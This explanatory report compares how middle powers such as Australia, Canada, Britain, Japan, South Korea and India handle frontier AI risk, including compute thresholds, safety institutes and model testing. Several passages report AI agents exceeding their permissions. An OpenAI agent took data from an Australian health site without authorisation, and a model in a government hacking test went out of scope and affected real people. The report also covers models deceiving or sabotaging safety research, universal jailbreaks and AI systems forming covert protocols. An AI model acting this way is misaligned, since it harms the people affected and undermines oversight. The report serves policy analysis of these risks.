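# How the national AI strategies of middle powers deal with frontier AI risk, cooperation with developers and changes to the law

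## What are middle powers, frontier AI and national AI strategies?

In AI policy, a middle power is a country that cannot match the United States or China in developing AI but wants influence over how others build, use and govern it. Most such countries have a national AI strategy, a published statement of the government's aims, spending and planned rules. The early strategies dealt mainly with research and industry. Since about 2023, governments have also had to consider frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Governments fear, to differing degrees, that such models could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, or could act against their developers' intentions. Hardly any of the companies that make these models answer to a middle power's parliament, so these governments have to work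 out what they can achieve by law and what they can only ask developers to do.

"Frontier" is a relative term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a team under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI" without defining it further. Australia's government uses the term for "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted in the law firm Piper Alderman's commentary *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Relative definitions like these do not go out of date, but a company cannot tell from them whether its own model is covered.

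Legislators have therefore turned to numerical thresholds, which give certainty, though nobody seems sure which numbers to use. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, California's law SB 53 uses a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The strictest rules apply only to developers with $500 million or more in revenue. New York's legislators at first added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. In March 2026 they dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording.

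An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools with little supervision. It can create files, act on websites and hand parts of a job to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy also increased. An agent can do harm in a middle power even if nobody there has bought or installed it. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health department website in June 2026 and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September.

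### Which countries count as middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, by which a country tries to develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but aim to influence its development, deployment and governance at home and abroad.

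Australia's use of the term "middle power" comes from diplomacy. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian Government calls the country a "responsible middle-power" and hopes to use that role to get safety, transparency and inclusion into international norms. In the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Address to the ANU International Relations Society Conference* (2026), an assistant minister traced this self-image to 1945, when Australian delegates in San Francisco argued for the rights of smaller states in the United Nations Charter. According to the address, Australia cannot impose outcomes on others but can work with them to shape outcomes.

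Chatham House's definition of a middle power and the idea of a "responsible" middle power cover different countries. Any government with too little computing power and enough ambition meets Chatham House's definition, so its table includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as Canada and Sweden. "Responsible" describes conduct, and countries apply the word to themselves. Australia clearly meets Chatham House's definition but is not among the sixteen countries (plus the EU) in the table. This is most likely because the institute wanted countries that already had a strategic plan and looked particularly at Europe and Southeast Asia, and Australia's plan came out only about ten weeks before the paper.

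The United Kingdom counts as a middle power because the test is how far a country is from the top two. It was one of the great powers of 1945 and ranks fourth in the 2024 index of AI capacity that Chatham House uses, behind the United States, China and Singapore, but Chatham House judges that fully home-grown AI is not realistic for Britain on economic or practical grounds. The same applies to France, fifth in the index, and Germany, seventh. Unlike the other middle powers, EU members share an AI Act that covers general-purpose models across the single market, so France and Germany help write rules for far more customers than their own.

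The term "middle power" is used loosely, but sources mostly agree on which countries it covers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) applies it to Britain, Japan and European nations. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, has used it of Germany (Ekonomim, *Avustralya Dışişleri Bakanı Wong*) and of India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea (ABC Color, *Australia busca mayor autonomía estratégica*, 2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge uses it more broadly, for nearly every country outside the top two. The countries that matter most for frontier AI policy are Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the larger EU members.

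### Four instruments with different force

Press coverage tends not to distinguish between four kinds of government document. A government can announce any of them in the same way, but the consequences for a company that ignores one vary greatly by kind.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategy | Nobody in law; the government answers for it politically | Criticism in parliament and the press, perhaps lost votes |
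| Statute | Everyone within its scope, including foreign companies where it covers them | Fines, court orders or prosecution, as the act provides |
| Memorandum of understanding | The two signatories, normally in good faith only | Complaint or withdrawal; normally no claim in court |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made the promise, by its own choice | Damage to its reputation, and pressure for a statute |

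People most often confuse strategies with statutes, because strategies usually include promises of new statutes. In its 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, Canada's government promises to modernise consumer privacy law and introduce online safety laws, but companies have no new laws to obey until Parliament passes them. Australia's announcement of 10 November 2026 also created no legal duties. Ministers spoke of mandatory protections and "significant penalties" for frontier developers, but Piper Alderman noted the next day that they had published no draft legislation, no starting date and no threshold for deciding which models fall in scope.

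Memoranda of understanding suit governments that want to cooperate before they have decided exactly what they want to achieve. The Australian Government lists one with Singapore on AI, which covers ethical development and sharing knowledge. If either government loses interest, the other can do little about it.

Most frontier AI risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into legal requirements. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for American federal law, calls for harmonised legal frameworks to replace voluntary commitments and "isolated regulatory interventions". Because OpenAI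 sells everywhere, it has its own reasons to prefer a single set of rules over separate regulations.

The categories overlap in some cases. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among those that have signed, but the underlying AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not run may well breach ordinary consumer law on misleading claims. The legal duty then comes from the consumer statute, and the company's promise is evidence of the breach.

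### A Canadian hospital and a foreign model

An American company might train a model in the United States, run it from a data centre in Ireland and sell access to a hospital in Toronto, which uses it to monitor patients' records for signs of trouble. One Toronto hospital already uses AI in this way. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes CHARTWatch, a Canadian-made system at St. Michael's Hospital that tracks readings such as blood pressure and heart rate and warns staff hours before a patient deteriorates. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital started using it. A hospital would not want to lose such a tool at short notice.

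Canadian law easily reaches the hospital end of this chain. Public authorities can decide whether the hospital may buy the system, what patient data it may send abroad, and whether a doctor must check each warning. Much of this power lies with the provinces, which run health care, but federal regulators can require a licence for software that works as a medical device. Privacy law can bind the American company in its Canadian business, and a court can enforce a fine against any assets it has there.

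The company chose the model's training data, safeguards and pre-release tests in the United States, and it can alter or retire the model when it likes. Chatham House explains that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Ireland has jurisdiction over the building. The Canadian government can object to an American data demand or an Irish court order, but it cannot overrule either.

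Moving the servers to Toronto would end Ireland's involvement, but the CLOUD Act would still apply because it depends on where the company is headquartered, not where the data is stored. The Government of Canada therefore wants infrastructure that is under Canadian control as well as on Canadian soil, and that does not rely on platforms a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. A wholly Canadian data centre might still run an American model, however. The strategy estimates that Canadian commercial demand for AI computing will be 5.5 gigawatts in 2030. The partnerships that Ottawa was finalising had proposed 850 megawatts by then, about 15 per cent of that demand.

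Middle powers can also set conditions for selling AI in their markets, but this power is easy to overrate. Canada could pass a law under which nobody may sell a frontier model in the country without, for example, showing the results of safety tests. The law would influence a developer in California only if the developer wanted the Canadian market more than it disliked the condition. If the developer withdrew, a hospital using its model would lose the tool. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's economic, social and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Governments can reduce that exposure by specialising, siding with one of the two leaders, pooling resources or buying from a wider range of suppliers, but Chatham House concludes that most cannot become completely independent.

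### What frontier models can do in December 2026, and who makes them

Evidence about AI capabilities goes out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses material from before December 2025, found that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, the best result in the report was gold-medal performance on school olympiad problems. The cyber results matter more to governments. In one competition cited in the report, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers were also already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and it was written before the Australian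 breach of June 2026, which Boston 25 News describes as the first of its kind. The report also found that performance was uneven. Systems that could answer expert-level questions had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

The strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Poorer countries can build on these cheaply, but a developer cannot recall one after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that their safeguards are easier to remove. Middle powers also have their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The Government of Canada calls Cohere one of only a handful of frontier model companies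 in the world, which overstates its position if "frontier" means the top of the capability rankings. Cohere competes in a narrower market, selling to businesses and governments that need to keep sensitive data secure. Leicht and Ball (2026) would not count this as failure, because *The Race Worth Winning* argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

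### From research funding to rules, 2017 to 2026

In March 2017 Canada's federal government set aside C$125 million for its first national AI strategy, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. CIFAR, a research organisation, used the money to fund research chairs and institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Germany followed in 2018 with a strategy for "Made in Germany" AI, which Chatham House links to a federal package of €5 billion. Both governments saw AI mainly as an industry in which to compete.

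ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, at Bletchley Park in England, governments declared that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and commissioned the international report that Bengio's team now writes. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI safety had become a subject for heads of government, and sixteen companies made voluntary promises there to publish safety frameworks.

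By the Paris summit in February 2025, the discussion had shifted to dependence. President Emmanuel Macron described AI as a question of sovereignty and later said there is "no such thing as happy vassalage". Britain's 2025 action plan promised sovereign computing infrastructure, and in June South Korea announced a $75 billion investment. Australia released its plan in December. The Otago Daily Times opinion piece *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* called it a major reversal because the government had dropped mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and would rely on existing law, with help from a new A$30 million safety institute.

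In 2026 Canada replaced its research strategy with *AI for All*, which makes trust and sovereignty priorities alongside adoption and adds C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Australia changed course again on 15 July, when the government promised Australian Standards for AI, with legal obligations for large data centres (Albanese Government, *AI in Australia's interests*, 2026). On 10 November it extended the plan to frontier developers. Two weeks later, Wong put AI among the main concerns of Australian foreign policy and compared the task ahead to nuclear non-proliferation (The Straits Times, *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*).

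## Which dangers do the strategies count as frontier risks?

Cyber attack is the only frontier danger that middle powers consistently include in their AI strategies. The strategies differ on whether to include biological and chemical weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting outside human oversight, so that people cannot readily stop it) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers define as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Few governments publish a list of frontier risks, so readers have to gather them from passages on security, trust and research.

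The documents are of different kinds. Canada's *AI for All* and Australia's National AI Plan are national strategies, and the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* is the safety chapter of the Australian plan. The Government of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) replaced a first plan that was less than seven months old. An expert committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The British entry comes from a press release about AI risk, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), so more of it is about danger than would be the case in a plan for the whole economy.

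| Country and date | Cyber attack | Biological or chemical misuse | Loss of control | AGI | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, December 2025 | Yes | Indirectly, through a group on synthetic biology | Not in the safety chapter | Yes, as a future threat | Home Affairs on security; each regulator in its own field |
| Canada, June 2026 | Yes, briefly | No | Only in a profile of a research body | No | Minister of AI and Digital Innovation |
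| United Kingdom, October 2026 | Yes | Not among the measures announced | Yes | Not among the measures announced | Cabinet Office, with security bodies and the digital department |
| Japan, July 2026 | Yes, at length | Yes, in a line on terrorism | Not by name | No | A headquarters under the prime minister |
| India, November 2025 | Yes | Not among its risk categories | Yes, as one of six categories | Not by name | Ministry of Electronics and IT |

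South Korea does not fit the table because its AI Basic Act classifies AI systems rather than dangers. Systems are "high-impact" if they may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in sectors such as energy, health care and nuclear power, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A separate safety duty applies to very large models. Neither category depends on the type of danger, such as a hacked power grid, a pathogen or a system that escapes supervision. The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of both.

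Singapore is also hard to classify. In a survey of other countries' rules, the Government of India describes Singapore's approach as voluntary and based on particular uses, with tools (Veritas and AI Verify) that let organisations test for fairness and transparency. Singapore addresses the more extreme dangers mainly through research, as host of the Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities.

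### Four dangers, unevenly covered

Japan says the most about cyber attacks. Its government describes attacks in which an AI agent finds vulnerabilities, works out a procedure, carries it out and revises it as it goes. Under Project YATA-Shield, ministries are to scan critical government systems with frontier models, warn infrastructure operators, and try out measures in fields such as finance before extending them to others. In Britain, two similar pilots have found and fixed more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the Cabinet Office wants to extend the programme. Both governments are probably right to use the technology they are worried about, since attackers will use it anyway.

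Canada deals with the subject briefly. The government will work with frontier companies and international partners to protect people and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It also plans to work with police and intelligence agencies to speed up the testing and use of Canadian technologies for cyber defence and threat detection.

All the strategies mention cyber risk, probably because most of these countries had a cyber security agency before they had an AI strategy, and because officials can count the vulnerabilities they fix.

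Biological and chemical misuse gets far less attention. Japan promises to respond to terrorism that uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons and puts the National Police Agency in charge, but it mentions this in the same line as AI-enabled fraud. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, but the Australian Government does not explain what the group is looking for. The Government of India compares AI to biotechnology and nuclear energy, which also have good and bad uses, but leaves biological weapons out of its six categories of risk. None of this proves neglect, because officials have good reasons not to publish their worries about weapons, and a public strategy is a poor guide to what the security services are doing.

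Britain and India use "loss of control" to describe rather different problems. Britain is concerned with autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and ministers are considering whether to cover them in the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. India's committee notes that AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict. It recommends putting a human at critical decision points and using automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for that. Its example is high-speed share trading, where a program that gets out of control is still doing the kind of thing its owner built it to do. Human checkpoints are less useful against a system that bypasses them. The committee also raises the possibility that AI systems might set up covert protocols among themselves, but it recommends the same checkpoints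 for this, plus monitoring standards and audit trails.

Japan's nearest equivalent is accidental large-scale failure from a chain of malfunctions, which involves no evasion. Canada's strategy comes closest in its profile of LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that can oversee other developers' agents. The strategy presents LawZero as a national strength, alongside the model company Cohere, but does not describe the danger that would make such oversight necessary.

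Australia's ministers soon went further than their December plan. In July, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton told a conference in Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). By then the country's new AI Safety Institute was working with the national science agency, CSIRO, on alignment (getting AI systems to act on their users' goals and values). It was also studying, with the Gradient Institute, what happens when AI agents deal with each other unsupervised.

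Only the Australian text uses the term AGI, in half a sentence about "emerging threats" on which national security agencies work with foreign partners, and it does not define the term. India's committee notes that some experts expect AI to outperform people in communication, research and creative work within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance, but does not use the term. Leaving it out need not weaken a strategy, because there is no agreed test for AGI, and a government can prepare for a model that breaks into networks without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

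The dangers a strategy lists seem to depend on which part of government is responsible for AI, although five documents are too few to be sure. The British statement came from the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and it is mostly about attacks, incidents and evasion. Canada's AI minister also runs a regional economic development agency, and the Canadian strategy is mostly about jobs, computing and growth. India's IT ministry is responsible for both promoting AI and giving guidance on regulating it. A proposed AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate the other ministries. Japan has tried to avoid the problem by spreading responsibility across the government. Its AI headquarters includes the whole cabinet, and twelve bodies share the main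 cyber security item, which the Cabinet Secretariat coordinates.

### Upstream risks and downstream harms

Australia's government sorts AI dangers by where they arise, into upstream risks and downstream harms. *Keep Australians safe* defines upstream risks as model capabilities, and ways of building and training models and systems, that can create or amplify harm. Downstream harms are the effects people may experience when someone uses an AI system. For example, a model's ability to write malicious code is an upstream risk, and a pensioner's loss of savings to an AI-assisted scam is a downstream harm.

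The distinction also determines the AI Safety Institute's role. The institute studies upstream risks and shares its findings. It has a supporting role on downstream harms, because the Australian Government considers existing departments and regulators best placed to judge AI in their own sectors.

Suppose a company overseas asks an AI agent to collect public health statistics. Without being told to, the agent finds a flaw in the login page of an Australian government site, gets in and copies patients' records. (The case is invented, but it resembles the Australian breach of June 2026.) Part of this is easy to classify. The agent's ability to find the flaw is upstream, and so is any training that rewarded it more for finishing tasks than for staying within bounds. The exposure of the records is downstream, and a privacy regulator would recognise it at once.

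The company's own decisions are harder to classify. It may have given the agent open internet access, kept no proper logs and had nobody monitoring it. These decisions could count as upstream, as part of how the "system" was built, or as downstream, as part of how the company used it. The safety institute and the privacy regulator could each reasonably think the other was responsible. Another difficulty is that nobody in Australia, including the patients, was using AI in this case.

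Suppose the agent gets in and looks around but leaves without copying anything. No patient is affected, so a regulator has no downstream harm to pursue. But the incident would be among the most valuable evidence available to anyone studying upstream risk, because it shows how the model behaves outside a laboratory. Without a reporting channel, the safety institute might never hear of it. British ministers are looking at how operators could identify and report such near misses, though the Cabinet Office has left the details to be worked out with parliamentarians and technical experts.

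The same case is also hard to classify under other countries' categories. It fits Japan's description of an autonomous cyber attack well, since that description does not require a human attacker. But several of the Japanese countermeasures are aimed at people who use AI maliciously, and this case involves no such person. Under the British description, the case counts as a loss of control if the agent evaded oversight. That term seems too strong if the operator could have switched the agent off at any moment but was not looking, and "misaligned behaviour" would be a better one.

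Australia's distinction is therefore more useful for dividing work than for classifying incidents. It at least makes someone responsible for examining models before they cause harm, which a system of sector regulators alone would not do.

### Three ways to decide which models count

After naming a danger, governments still have to decide which models a rule should apply to. They can base this on how much computation was used to train a model, what the model can do, or how it compares with the best models of its day.

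Computation has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Article 23(1) of South Korea's draft enforcement decree sets a minimum ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Chambers' summary. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) reports the same figure from the ministry's legislative notice. The Basic Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters.

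Another law firm's guide, ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, also gives 10²⁶ but adds "per second". This must be a slip, because the threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, not how many a computer performs each second.

A rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to correct the parameters takes about four more. Take a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

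6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The result is nearly twice the European threshold and less than a fifth of the Korean one. The developer would cross the European threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. It would need roughly 83 trillion tokens to reach the Korean threshold with a model of the same size.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the estimate. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, although the developer could still advertise 200 billion parameters.

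ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, criticises the compute threshold as a blunt obligation. The threshold is blunt, but it mostly avoids catching ordinary software, which comes nowhere near 10²⁵ training operations. In the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of comments by Australian academics, the engineer Javaan Chahl argues that a legal definition of AI is almost bound to catch such software.

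How a law combines its criteria matters at least as much as its compute threshold. South Korea's safety duty applies only to models that meet all the criteria, some of which the minister sets according to the state of the technology and the degree of risk. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls below the compute threshold, so it is exempt however dangerous it turns out to be. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicts that the duty will cover only a very limited set of advanced models. The EU regulates particular uses of AI and also sets a technical threshold, although the article says the EU focuses on uses and South Korea on thresholds. Exceeding the EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model is covered, which the developer can try to rebut, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities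 are comparable. The Korean rule is therefore more likely than the European one to miss a small dangerous model, and less likely to cover a large harmless one.

A definition by capability comes closer to what governments fear. A law could cover, for example, any model that can break into a defended network without human help. But nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has trained and tested it, and the answer may change when a user gives it better tools. A developer therefore cannot be sure of its legal duties before it spends a few hundred million dollars on training. Japan's plan refers throughout to "highly capable frontier AI" without defining the phrase. That does no harm while the government is only choosing models to scan its own networks, but a law that imposed fines would need a definition.

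The remaining option is to cover the most advanced models at a given time, as in the Australian wording about models at the "cutting edge". This leaves companies unsure whether they are covered and makes a model's status depend on its rivals. When a competitor releases something better, last year's leading model may no longer meet the definition, even though it is still just as good at finding vulnerabilities. A relative definition is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but a poor way to decide when a model is no longer a concern.

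The EU's Act uses all three. Its underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it uses the compute figure as a quick way to identify such models. South Korea also combines compute with a comparison to the state of the art. For a country that has not yet legislated, a compute threshold with a power to add models that fall below it looks like the best compromise, provided that someone in government can judge capabilities well enough to use the power.

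### How much of the plans is about safety

Critics complained almost as soon as Australia's plan appeared that it treated safety as an afterthought. Rajesh Johnsam of Flinders University pointed out in the Science Media Centre collection that safety came only in Actions 7, 8 and 9, at the end. Joseph Davis of the University of Sydney thought the plan was weakest on known and emerging risks. Three months later, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the official safety plan was little more than a single dot point, Action 7, and rested on the claim that existing law is adequate.

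The content of Actions 7 to 9 is better evidence for the critics than their number or position. Three actions out of nine is a respectable share, and being last on a list proves little. Under Action 7, the Australian Government lists eight areas of work on risks and harms, but only two, safety science and AI security, deal directly with advanced models or national security threats. The other six concern consumer protection, online abuse, copyright, health care, medical devices and privacy. Action 8 is mostly guidance for businesses that adopt AI, and Action 9 is diplomacy.

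The budget supports the same conclusion. Weatherall puts the Australian institute's funding at A$29.4 million over four years, or just over A$7 million a year. Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, spends about A$11 million a year on its institute, and Britain allocated around A$460 million to its own in the 2025 spending review.

The same complaint applies to Canada's strategy. The pillar on protecting Canadians takes up three of the strategy's fifty pages, and most of it concerns privacy, children, deepfakes, elections and product certification. Jobs and training have their own pillar, and several pillars deal with sovereignty. Of the more than fifty "key actions", one addresses security threats from advanced AI and another gives C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A programme to help artists use AI also gets C$50 million, and subsidised computing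 for smaller companies gets an additional C$700 million.

Governance is one of four policy sections in Japan's plan, and a good part of that section covers cyber security, but the plan starts from a shrinking population and a shortage of workers. India's committee gives more attention to deepfakes, bias, and the safety of women and children than to loss of control. It also advises regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being. That is sound advice for a regulator with few staff, but it gives the lowest priority to harms that have not yet happened.

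Governments reply to the critics that safety supports growth, because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. The Government of Canada says that trust is "not a brake on innovation". Australia's government argues that the country cannot seize the economic opportunities of AI without trust. India's committee made trust the first of its seven principles, and the country's Press Information Bureau still presented it as the foundation of AI policy in February 2026. If they are right, a privacy law also promotes growth, and we can learn little from counting the pages on safety.

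There is some evidence that distrust holds back the use of AI. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey that its government cites, and only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Farida Akhtar, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, told the Science Media Centre that worries about privacy and cyber security, and confusion over liability, discourage people from continuing to use automated financial advice. But according to the Canadian strategy, 78 per cent of firms that have not adopted AI say they do not see how it would benefit what they sell, and better safeguards would not change that.

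The bigger problem is that the trust argument works much better for some dangers than for others. People notice when a chatbot leaks their medical history, and they may stop using it. They are unlikely to find out whether the model behind their bank's chatbot could help somebody make a toxin, and the toxin's victims may never have used AI. The argument therefore gives governments a strong reason to pass privacy laws and label deepfakes, but a much weaker one to test models for weapons knowledge. The Australian and Canadian plans strike roughly this balance.

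None of these strategies develops the plausible argument that preventing a serious incident also protects adoption, because one such incident would frighten people away from harmless products too. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more direct in October, when he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That advice applies whether or not people's trust is at stake.

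## How does a government test AI models it did not build?

Narayan's advice leaves developers to judge whether they can control a system's risks. A government that wants to judge for itself needs people who can examine a model and a company willing to provide one. Most of the middle powers have given this job to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks. Britain set up the first in 2023, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) still has the most money and probably the best access to models.

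### From access to publication

An institute first needs access to the model. No British law requires developers to provide it, so AISI depends on voluntary agreements. Its staff then choose which dangers to measure, mainly cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. The institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described this as a move away from wider concerns such as misinformation, but Peter Kyle, the minister at the time, said the work would not change.

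The claim that a model "could help an attacker" is too vague to test, so evaluators have to turn it into a task with a definite end, such as taking control of a particular computer on a simulated network (a cyber range). In biology and chemistry, they have compared models with PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and studied whether a model helps non-experts with laboratory work. They run each task several times because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

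A government also has to run its tests safely, and AISI has failed to do so at least once. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

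The results go to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release and may publish the findings itself. Anthropic, for example, reports AISI's cyber-range tests alongside five of its own evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model. Ministers also get the results. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, told company leaders in an open letter in April 2026 that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

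Publication is usually the last step in testing. AISI puts evaluations of named models on its website, with technical papers for some of them. In December 2025 it also published a Frontier AI Trends Report based on two years of testing. The report makes no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

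### Four kinds of access

Anyone with a subscription can test a model through its public interface. This is the best way to find out what an ordinary customer or criminal can get from the model, but it is a poor test of what the model itself can do. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a risky cyber security request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outside tester could easily end up measuring Opus 4.8 by mistake.

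With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure a model's underlying ability, which shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting round the protections. To learn how hard the protections are to get round, evaluators have to attack the model with all its safeguards on, which AISI also does. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

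Access before release gives the developer time to fix problems, or at least to warn the people who run vulnerable networks. But the developer may keep changing the model after it is tested. OpenAI pointed out in December that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards. The versions can also differ in capability. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

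Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for a government to test. They matter because staff may let them write code, run experiments or help with safety research months before any customer sees them. AISI has worked around the problem by simulating such a workplace, in collaboration with Anthropic, to test whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage the safety research they were assigned to help with. This kind of test can show a tendency in the model, but not what permissions the company really gives its internal agents or whether anybody reads the logs. METR has come closer to measuring actual internal use, with an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, based on a model that the company had not released. An evaluator needs access to the company's records and staff, as well as the model,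 to produce that kind of finding.

### Seven institutes compared

The government bodies that test AI have confusingly similar names. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation even share an abbreviation, CAISI.

| Body | Home and mandate | Money | Published work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Central government; tests frontier models and researches safeguards and loss of control | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | Evaluations of named models, a trends report, incident reports |
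| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | Industry department; tests models, supports regulators, works on international rules | A$29.9 million announced | Joint tests with other countries |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal government, with research through CIFAR; studies the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million at its launch in 2024, C$50 million more in 2026 | Funded research, joint tests |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency; develops evaluation methods and guidance | Through its host agency | Guides to safety evaluation and to adversarial testing, joint tests |
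| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute; evaluates and researches AI risks | Through its host agency | Joint tests, including of AI agents |
| AI Safety Institute (Singapore) | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University; researches testing methods | About A$11 million a year | Joint tests across languages and of agents |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission; research, standards and advice | Through the IndiaAI Mission | Mainly funded projects, on subjects such as deepfakes and bias |

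None of the seven institutes can forbid a release or order a foreign developer to hand over a model. South Korea's comes closest to an exception, because the country's AI Basic Act provides for it by name, but the act leaves enforcement to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

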